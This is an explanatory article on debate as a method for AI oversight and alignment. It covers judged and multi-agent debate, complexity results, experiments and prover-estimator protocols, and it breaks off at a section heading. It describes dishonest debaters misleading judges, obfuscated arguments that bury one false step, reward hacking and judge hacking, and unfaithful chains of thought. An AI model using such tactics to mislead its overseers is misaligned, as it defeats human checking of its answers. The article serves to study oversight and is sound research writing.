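# Does multi-perspective debate AI make reasoning easier to inspect and improve alignment?

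## What is multi-perspective debate AI, and what is claimed for it?

Multi-perspective debate AI is a loose name for AI systems that present competing arguments or several points of view instead of a single answer. Most of them use language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next in text by training on very large collections of it, and that can write arguments and objections on almost any subject. Advocates hope that readers will find it easier to see what an answer is based on and where it goes wrong. They also hope for better alignment, meaning AI systems that act as people intend and in keeping with human values. Their reasoning is that a model that has to withstand criticism during training might learn to be more honest.

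Both hopes respond to the fact that a single model's fluent answer gives readers little help in judging whether it is right. This problem grows as models take on questions that readers could not have answered alone. Researchers have proposed quite different remedies, even among those called "debate".

### Three designs

In judged debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who is either a person or another AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Both systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, a traveller asks where to go on vacation, and one system answers Alaska while the other answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first system objects that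 the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought of any of this, and now has to settle a question about passports instead of comparing every possible destination. OpenAI's announcement of the idea, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. In a common variant, one system proposes an answer and the other criticises it. The judge usually knows less or is less capable than the debaters, since a judge who could already answer the question would have little need for them.

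Multi-agent debate normally has no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model answer a question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked for an updated response, and repeated the step. One problem was to count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy made a mistake in its algebra and answered 225. Another worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading that solution, the first copy corrected its ruby count but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560; after one more exchange, it agreed on 595. The aim is a better joint answer, whether or not a person reads the exchange. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky,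 Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this kind of group discussion from debate before a judge. The distinction matters because agreement among the copies is not evidence that an outsider could have followed the argument.

A multi-perspective answer is a single response that sets out several defensible views, with no contest between them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Their term "Overton pluralism", adapted from the "Overton window" of acceptable political opinion, refers to the aim of giving all the reasonable answers to a question instead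 of picking one.

The differences are clearest on concrete questions. The table compares the treasure chest example with a question of values, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The second example comes from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani (2026). The entries are typical outputs, not recorded ones.

| Design | How many gems are in the chest? | Should the city expand car-free streets? |
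|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single answer | 595, perhaps with the working | One recommendation, such as expanding them with exemptions |
| Judged debate | One system defends 595 and the other 560; each attacks the other's arithmetic, and the judge picks | One system argues for expansion and the other for keeping current access; the judge picks |
| Multi-agent debate | Several models compare their working and settle on 595 | Several models read one another's recommendations and settle on one, quite possibly a compromise |
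| Multi-perspective answer | 595 alone, since no other answer is defensible | Three positions with reasons for each: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access |

Every design should reach the same number on the gems question, and anyone with an answer key can check it. On the streets question, the designs differ. A judge's verdict there reflects at least in part what the judge prefers, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that debates over value-laden questions, where human biases come into play, still needed testing. Multi-agent debate has a different problem. Du and colleagues found that their models almost always converged on a single answer, and described them as relatively "agreeable". Convergence is convenient in arithmetic, but on a political question it may remove the disagreement that a multi-perspective answer is meant to preserve.

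A system can fairly be described as multi-perspective without showing users what each agent said. xAI's *Multi Agent*, the developer documentation for a feature of the Grok models, describes teams of four or sixteen agents that discuss a query while a designated leader writes the reply. By default, the user receives only the leader's output, and the other agents' reasoning stays encrypted. By contrast, Model Council, a mode of Microsoft's Copilot research tool, runs the same question through GPT and Claude models, gives the reader both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and disagree.

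### What the advocates say

CeSIA's *Debate*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, makes the boldest claims. It says that debate "forces the model to justify its outputs and reasoning clearly and thoroughly", which makes the results easier for people to understand and trust. It also says that debate draws out knowledge that a model has but would not otherwise reveal, and saves the judge from checking every detail. The chapter later qualifies these claims by noting that the explanation does not have to match the model's internal thought process. To study that process, researchers still need interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Justifying an answer here means offering reasons that a judge can check, which is easily confused with reporting how the model reached the answer.

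The corresponding claim for systems that present several values goes back to a single sentence. Sorensen and colleagues write that modelling pluralism may increase interpretability "by enabling a clearer relationship between decisions and their source". They offer no experiment to support this, and they apply it to what they call steerable pluralism, in which a model answers from a specified perspective, not to answers that list many views. The claim is plausible for steerable pluralism. If a city asks for advice that puts people with limited mobility first, everyone knows which value the advice should serve. But the reader of an answer that lays out three positions on car-free streets can't see why the model chose those three or what shaped its account of each.

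Hopes that debate will improve alignment rest mostly on using it in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when people rate the responses, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback when another AI model does. BlueDot's introductory explainer, *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, describes the worry that this method has worked so far because people can still understand and assess what the models produce. With debate, raters would instead judge an argument between two models, where one has a strong incentive to point out what is wrong with the other's answer.

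Advocates want debate to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that raters tend to reward by mistake. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model gains its score by exploiting a judge's errors or biases, and debaters can do it too.

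Getting better at debate would not necessarily make a system better aligned. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Irving, 2025), written with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, divides the argument into four conditions: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate implies being mostly honest, the system stays honest after deployment, and its work can tolerate some errors. A training run can show that a model wins debates, but the claim that winning requires honesty is separate, and much of the theory of debate is meant to defend it.

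### Four claims that can be tested

The statement that debate makes AI reasoning easier to inspect and improves alignment is too broad to test as a single claim. It contains at least four, and each could be true while the others are false.

The accuracy claim is that judges decide correctly more often when they have read a debate. Testing it requires questions with known answers and a measure of how the same or similar judges do without the debate. A clear improvement supports the claim for that kind of judge and question, while no change or a decline counts against it. Researchers have studied this claim more than the others, probably because it is the easiest to score.

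The faithfulness claim concerns the degree to which the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Researchers cannot judge its faithfulness by reading alone, so they run experiments. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier ones that cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer never changes, the written steps probably did not produce it. Another method plants a hint in the question and checks whether a model that used the hint mentions doing so. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1 to 20% of cases, and another in which faithfulness across twelve openly available models ranged from about 40 to 90%. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models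 for self-consistency, describes a more direct check, which is to change the factor that the model called decisive and see whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. An argument in a debate would have to pass tests like these before anyone could treat it as a record of how the model reached its view.

Debate may do little to make a model's own reasoning easier to inspect. In many debate experiments, researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, so the reasons it gives cannot be how it arrived at that answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the debaters also reasoned in private, and the judge saw only the finished arguments. Such arguments can still be useful, just as a proof can be valid even if its author was told to find one. But a reader who confirms that an argument is sound has not thereby inspected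 the model.

The behaviour claim is that models trained through debate behave better than models trained in the usual way. A fair test trains two models from the same starting point with the same judge, one through debate and one alone, and then measures something the judge's score does not capture. Kenton and Janzer's team did this with mathematics problems, using the answer key to evaluate the models but not to reward them. If reward keeps rising while the share of correct solutions falls, the model is hacking its judge, and the claim fails to the extent that debate does not reduce this. The team's result favoured debate. It does not carry over to faithfulness, because the judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning, and both players again kept their chains of thought hidden. It also remains open whether better mathematics under a fallible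 judge would extend to honesty in general.

The coverage claim, which applies to multi-perspective answers, is that the views in an answer are ones people actually hold and that no important view is missing. Wu and Bodhwani point out that generating many different answers does not establish this, since a model can produce varied views that nobody holds. Support would have to come from people. For example, residents of a city might find their own position on car-free streets in the answer and recognise the reasons given for it. Missing positions would count against the claim, and so would giving a view with little evidence or few followers the same standing as the rest, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues discuss as false balance. A test also has to name the population whose views the answer is meant to cover, because an answer that represents a country as a whole may omit what a particular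 group within it thinks.

### Why a debate result needs a comparison

A judge's accuracy after a debate doesn't show whether the debate helped unless it is compared with the judge's accuracy beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people answered two-option questions about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers had arranged for roughly half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The participants' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, a real improvement even though the final score was only slightly better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the AI judges, scored higher after debate, at 79%, but that was down from 85% before, a decline that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

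The simplest comparison is with direct answering, in which the judge answers without any AI argument. This comparison needs care when there is an information gap, meaning that the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. BlueDot reports a 2024 experiment in which weaker models reached the true answer 76% of the time with debate, against a baseline of 48%, but the baseline judge had not seen the text that the questions were about and was therefore guessing. Kenton and Siegel's team ran tests of the same type and compared debate with direct answering, both with and without the article. Judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered directly without the article, but not more accurate than when they had it. The debaters had therefore passed on useful information, which helps when the judge cannot read the source.

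Consultancy is debate without the opponent, so comparing the two shows what the opponent adds. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One adviser argues for one answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, while the judge asks questions. They doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge would get as much argument per round as in a debate. With people in all the roles, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. Consultancy represents the worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

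Consultancy differs from ordinary advice in a way that affects how to interpret the results. A judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time, because the experimenters make the consultants wrong half the time. With an ordinary adviser who is right 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, so outperforming it is only modest evidence for debate. One remedy is open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues go further by adding one component at a time. They measure how well the judge model solves the problem alone, then how well it assesses a proposed answer, first without help, then with a one-sided defence of that answer, and finally with a critic as well. Any gain at the last step is probably due to the critic.

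Multi-agent debate needs a different control, because asking several models is an advantage even without any debate. On grade-school mathematics, Du and colleagues got 77% accuracy from a single model, 81% from a majority vote among separate answers, and 85% from three models debating over two rounds. About half the apparent gain came from asking more than once, and the rest could be due to chance, since each figure has an uncertainty of around four points. Debate seems to have helped much more on plain arithmetic, where voting raised accuracy only from 67% to 69% and debate raised it to 82%. But two rounds of debate also use more responses than a single vote. The 2024 Kenton paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which both methods used the same number of responses on reasoning tasks, and debate did no better than voting.

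## Why might competing arguments let a weak judge check a strong AI?

Adding an opponent is worthwhile only if the judge gains something a single adviser could not provide. The theory of judged debate suggests that an opponent who has found the mistake in a long argument can point to it, and the judge can check that one step much more easily than the whole argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving traces the idea to Paul Christiano's earlier work on breaking complex questions into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly. In a debate, the two sides do this by arguing about smaller and smaller parts of the question.

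### The debate game

In the game that Irving and colleagues define, the two debaters make a limited number of statements before the judge picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning. Neither has to defend an assigned side, so both can argue for the truth, and they may give the same answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, a debater that lies should usually lose, and training that rewards winning should push both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing only its own. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close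 to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as AI trained without any safeguards.

The debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. In the vacation example, the system that proposed Alaska would lose if it answered the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, since Bali had already beaten Alaska. A debater can also win by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent made several other points. Human debating competitions, by contrast, penalise speakers who leave points unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find their rule unnatural, and may still believe a debater's most emotionally convincing point after another of its points proves misleading.

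### Finding one wrong number among 1,024

Suppose a company's records list 1,024 payments, and two AI debaters disagree about the total. Debater A claims it is $51,300. Debater B has added up the payments and found the correct total, $51,200. The judge doesn't have time to add them up.

The judge asks A for two subtotals, one for the first 512 payments and one for the last 512. They have to add up to $51,300, or the judge will notice. A gives $25,500 and $25,800. Since the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. B knows that the second should be $25,700 and challenges it. A then has to divide the $25,800 between two groups of 256 payments, and B again picks a group with a wrong subtotal. Each round halves the disputed group, and after ten halvings it contains a single payment, which A claims was $147. The judge looks it up and finds that it was $47.

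A could not have hidden the error by spreading it over many payments, or by making one half $300 too high and the other $200 too low, because a wrong total always has at least one wrong half. If A had told the truth, B could not have won, since every subtotal would have been right and the last payment would have matched the records. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, and would need only twenty additions for a million payments. B, however, has to add up all the payments to know the correct subtotals.

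The judge must also be able to trust the records. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Their example of halving is counting the prime numbers below some very large limit, where the judge ends up testing whether one number is prime.

### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with their size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm called H, which cannot search through a set of possibilities that doubles with every symbol added to the input. The table shows which problems such a judge can settle with different kinds of help.

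| Help for the judge | Condition for answering "yes" to question q | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P: problems the judge can solve alone |
| One adviser submits a written solution x | There is an x for which H(q, x) = 1 | NP: problems whose solutions the judge can check |
| Two debaters take turns, and the number of turns may grow polynomially | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

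Suppose a judge wants to know whether a school can have a timetable without clashes. If it can, a single AI can show this by producing the timetable for the judge to check. If it can't, the AI has nothing comparable to show. In a debate, one AI can claim that no such timetable exists, and the other can win by producing one. If the opponent fails, the judge has a reason to believe the claim, provided the opponent would have found a timetable if there were one.

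PSPACE, which most researchers believe is far larger than NP, includes the question of which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. No one could examine all the possible games, but two perfect players can answer the question by playing one. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score. The general theorem has a short proof because mathematicians already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of alternating moves. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, but they conclude that, in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict what the system can do.

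### What "optimal play" assumes

The theorem applies when both debaters always make the best possible move. It assumes that they have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake within its limits. Irving and colleagues list both assumptions as weaknesses of the model. They also do not know whether debaters that play well but imperfectly would be mostly honest, or whether training would remain stable. Two debaters might both learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win.

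Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters knew how the judge decides, but in this model they have to learn it from the verdicts. One example repeats a single yes-or-no question. A good argument convinces the judge of the correct answer whatever the reply, while a bad argument leads the judge to accept whichever answer the opponent names. If training scores the opponent by its losses against the best possible debater, every reply scores the same because that debater would win anyway, so the opponent may just concede. There is then a one-in-four chance that the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, wins, and repeats the wrong answer forever. The problem disappears if training penalises the opponent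 only for losing rounds it could have won.

More worryingly, Lechner and colleagues prove that learning through debate can be much more vulnerable to judging errors than ordinary online learning is to occasional wrong feedback. In ordinary online learning, a learner makes predictions and gets feedback one case at a time, and its error rate can eventually fall to roughly the rate of errors in the feedback. In debate, for some problems that a learner with a perfect judge could master after d mistakes, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d.

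They also construct a case in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. They suggest paying more attention to training with cooperating agents. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of learning the right answer, and safety researchers cannot assume this.

### The 2018 image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a real debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small image classifier, the judge, to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

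In the debates, two automated players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. After declaring their digits, they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen six, or four in the shorter version. The player whose digit the judge rated as more likely won. The researchers did not train the players. To approximate optimal play, each player chose its pixels by simulating 10,000 possible continuations of the game, with full access to the judge.

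| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins when the liar names a digit first | Honest wins when the liar can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The honest player did well even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image and needed only one of them to work. The last column shows the results when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest player lost much of its advantage because the liar could adapt its lie to the revealed pixels. The honest player won only 51.0% of the time when it moved first with four pixels.

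In the six-pixel debates with declared digits, the liar won 11.1% of the time, mostly by passing off other digits as 8s or 9s. It was particularly easy to make a 5 look like an 8, or a 4 like a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was the rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels. The best way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to show a black spot where an 8 would be white, and the rule prevented this. If they are right, honest debaters can lose because the rules keep them from presenting the evidence they need.

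The experiment supports the idea that debate can help a judge who lacks information. It does not show how much an opponent helps, because it compared debate with random pixels rather than with pixels chosen by a single adviser. The debaters could also reveal only genuine pixels, whereas debaters who use words can make false statements.

The researchers therefore devised a second game in which people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything, but each can reveal one genuine pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar might claim it is a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. A player who thinks the other is lying about a pixel's colour can reveal that pixel and win, so declining to do so effectively concedes the point. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win, but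 the researchers left formal tests to later work.

### Debate with realistic computing power

In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps to defend the truth, which no real system could carry out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. They call these debates doubly efficient because the debaters' work is manageable and the judge's is much smaller.

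They also needed to represent human judgment, which no one can write out as an algorithm. They model it as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence in a contract is acceptable, without revealing how it decides. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what a person would answer. When the judge consults the oracle, a real person has to answer, so only the judge's questions take up human time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model and describes the aim of debate as solving broad classes of problems with few queries to this oracle.

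The simplest protocol applies to a task with explicit instructions, some of which call for human judgment:

1. Debater A carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Debater B repeats the work and names one step that A got wrong, together with the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those parts and checks the step, asking a person if it calls for judgment. A wins if the step is right and loses if it is wrong.

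If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by doing the task once. B has no error to point out if every step is right. People therefore answer the same number of questions however long the task is. In the contract example, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences. With the 1,024 payments, A could write down all 1,023 additions at once and B could name the faulty one, instead of going through ten rounds of halving.

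This protocol belongs to a family of debates with cross-examination, in which participants can question separate copies of a debater. The copies cannot see one another's answers, so a debater that invents answers as it goes risks contradicting itself. For debates without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use halving, in which A describes the state of the calculation at its midpoint, B disputes either the first or the second half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left.

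People often disagree, so a more elaborate version treats human answers as probabilities. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. At one step, A estimates that 75% of people would say a study has a clear methodological flaw. If B objects, the judge asks human raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. If B accepts the estimate, a random draw settles the step, with a 75% chance that the study counts as flawed. Each debater contributes a random number to the draw so that neither can rig it.

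In this version, the number of human answers the judge needs depends on K, which limits how much the final result can change when those answers change slightly. If K stays the same as tasks get longer, so does the number of answers, but that number can still be impractically large. With K equal to 1, the formula in the paper gives about 20 million answers to the disputed question. That figure applies to this protocol, and others may need far fewer.

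The guarantee also requires that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. It does not cover arguments whose flaws an honest debater could not find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, aims to mitigate this problem.

### When one adviser would be enough

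In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether the second debater is necessary. They point out that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Complexity theorists have known for more than three decades that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted adviser, if the judge chooses some of the questions at random. But that method requires an exact mathematical description of the whole task, so it doesn't work when some steps depend on human judgment.

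If one of the 1,024 payment entries is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding it, but an opponent can point it out. Random checks work much better when a conclusion would survive a few false entries, because an adviser would then have to falsify many of them to change the result. Chen and colleagues construct single-adviser methods for such conclusions, and argue that conclusions based on human judgment should be this robust anyway, since people make mistakes. The theoretical case for an opponent is therefore strongest when a single hidden error could overturn the answer.

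### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge needs to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge can inspect, across the question and the debate, and still be certain of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. The debate can be any length.

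Their method breaks a calculation into gates, simple operations that each turn two bits into one. A writes down the output of every gate, and B gives the address of one that is wrong. In a calculation with s gates, the address takes log₂(s) bits, the number of halvings needed to single out one gate. The judge reads the address and A's values for the gate's two inputs and its output, which are one bit each. The total is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a calculation with a million gates.

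The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. The judge can let A write out the calculation that decides who won a long debate and let B look for an error in it, rather than read the whole debate and do the calculation alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for essentially every problem that debate can solve efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Their conclusion that a million-bit question requires reading only around 20 bits, however complex the problem, is somewhat optimistic. Twenty is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on all million bits, and the number that their method guarantees to be enough grows with the size of the calculation. For a calculation with a trillion gates, it is about 43, which is still very few.

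These figures do not measure how long a person would need. Most of the bits are part of an address, and the final check is a simple logical operation, which is far easier than deciding whether a contract is fair. The debaters in the model also have unlimited computing power. The researchers leave open how the count would change if the judge had to consult human values, and whether debates between real language models would be even roughly as efficient.

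### What the judge leaves unread

This efficiency limits what the judge learns about the reasoning. In the payments example, the judge sees ten pairs of subtotals and one payment, and accepts or rejects the total without looking at the other 1,023 payments. Irving and colleagues describe the full justification for an answer as a tree of possible arguments and replies, usually too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through that tree. The path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if the debaters chose the strongest objections. When an opponent leaves a step unchallenged, the judge cannot tell from the transcript whether the step was sound or the opponent missed a flaw.

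The judge also doesn't have to understand the point in dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the conclusion follows from statements that both sides accept. The researchers expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might make a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

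A debate is therefore more useful for inspecting reasoning when the answer is wrong. If A's total is false, the judge learns which payment A misstated, whereas if it is true, the judge learns that one challenged payment was correct and very little else about why the total is right. The theorems also don't restrict how the debaters arrive at their arguments.

People who use the finished system might see even less. In the 2018 design, the debate can take place only during training, after which the system gives just its answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would keep the debate running after training but without a human judge, and would trust A's output unless B reported a flaw.

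## What can go wrong when the honest side cannot find the flaw?

In the payments example, debater B had added up every payment, so it always knew which half of the records contained the false one. Halving depends on that knowledge. If B knew only that the total was wrong, A could keep splitting its false total into smaller parts, and B would have to guess which part to challenge each time.

### How the problem appeared

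*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this difficulty in debates between people. The questions were physics problems about, for example, icebergs or a ball on a string. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected careful readers who would still find the problems hard.

Dishonest debaters first used simpler tricks, such as being evasive or shifting the meaning of a word. To stop this, the researchers made debaters commit to specific claims and added cross-examination, in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer for a debater. Even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

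To defend a false answer, a dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true. It then asserts that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it. At least one of these statements must be false, because together they imply a false answer, but the debater doesn't know which. It defends each statement in the same way, and then each of the new ones. In the version that Barnes and Christiano work out in formal logic, ten rounds produce 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false. Cross-examination doesn't help much, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either.

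RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built by multiplying two large primes, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest side could explain that checking its own proof is far easier than factoring. If nobody has found a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas a failure to find the factors means very little. In their physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an approach is suspicious, but cannot easily turn that experience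 into an argument a layperson can check.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. An opponent who cannot locate the error does no better, so training on these verdicts would reward the false argument 999 times out of 1,000.

Each extra check helps only a little. In the payments example, 100 random checks would probably miss a single false entry. Similarly, if the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, 100 checks that found no error would lower the probability of an error only from 50% to about 47%.

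If the judge instead rejected any long argument that the opponent insisted contained a hidden error, a dishonest opponent could defeat a sound argument by making the same claim. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments were also long and fragile. The arguments for two honest answers to their physics questions already had around 30 claims each when less than half written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

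The judge also can't dismiss an argument because it differs from the debater's own reasoning. Barnes and Christiano point out that honest debaters may have reached their answer through intuitions the judge doesn't share, and then have to construct a different argument for the judge. This limits what the judge can learn from the argument about how the debater reached its answer.

They conclude that we can trust debate only when an argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few. For example, if an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion fails only when at least 100 are false, checking 44 steps at random would find an error in a bad argument about 99% of the time. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

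The evidence consists of worked examples, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in these arguments. The tactic's value was also less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many easier ways to confuse the judge. Still, the examples give reason to doubt that two capable debaters will always find the decisive point. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

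One way to avoid the problem is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge, as in the doubly efficient protocols. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may not be possible. An AI might reach an answer through a short calculation whose steps only an AI can assess. The version a person could follow might be too long for even the AI to produce.

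### Estimates instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a different division of labour. Debater B no longer has to find the false step, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. A, the prover, argues for an answer, and B is the estimator. In simplified form, the debate runs as follows:

1. A answers a yes-or-no question, and B gives the probability that the answer is yes.
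2. A splits its case into a few subclaims.
3. B assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. It can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false without saying which.
4. A earns a reward if B's new probabilities conflict with its previous estimate and A correctly predicted whether that estimate was too high or too low. A loses by the same measure if it predicted the wrong direction.
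5. A chooses the subclaim on which it thinks B is most mistaken, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and A wins or loses according to how far B's estimate was from that judgment.

Suppose A defends a false answer with ten subclaims, splits each into ten, and splits each of those into ten again, giving 1,000 final claims, one of which is false. In the older form of debate, B has to guess which of ten claims contains the error three times in a row, and succeeds in one debate out of 1,000. In the new form, B says that the answer is false and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. Since B doesn't know which one, it gives each a 90% chance of being true. Its estimates rise to 99% for the claims at the next level and 99.9% for the final claims.

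A cannot expect to profit by betting against these estimates unless it knows where the error is. If it bets that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, for an average of zero. B has admitted its uncertainty, and A must now show that B is wrong, which a liar can't do without knowing where its own argument fails.

The paper proves two main results, which depend on the number of rounds, d, and on ρ (rho), which measures how fragile the argument is. First, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, provided it knows the answer to every subclaim that might come up. Second, for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Lying therefore lowers the reward, and if training reaches an equilibrium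 in which the estimator always responds well to the prover's strategy, the prover will answer almost all questions correctly.

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to train one. Its method for constructing B's probabilities needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. B's strategy also has to consult A's, which is reasonable if the two are copies of one model but not if A is much more capable than B. The bound on B's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the paper treats q as a small fixed number. It leaves experiments with language models to future work.

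The guarantee concerns averages, so the judge can still be wrong about individual questions. The first version of the proof had a mistake in its definition of fragility, which three additional co-authors found and corrected in the July 2026 revision.

### Which true arguments would fail

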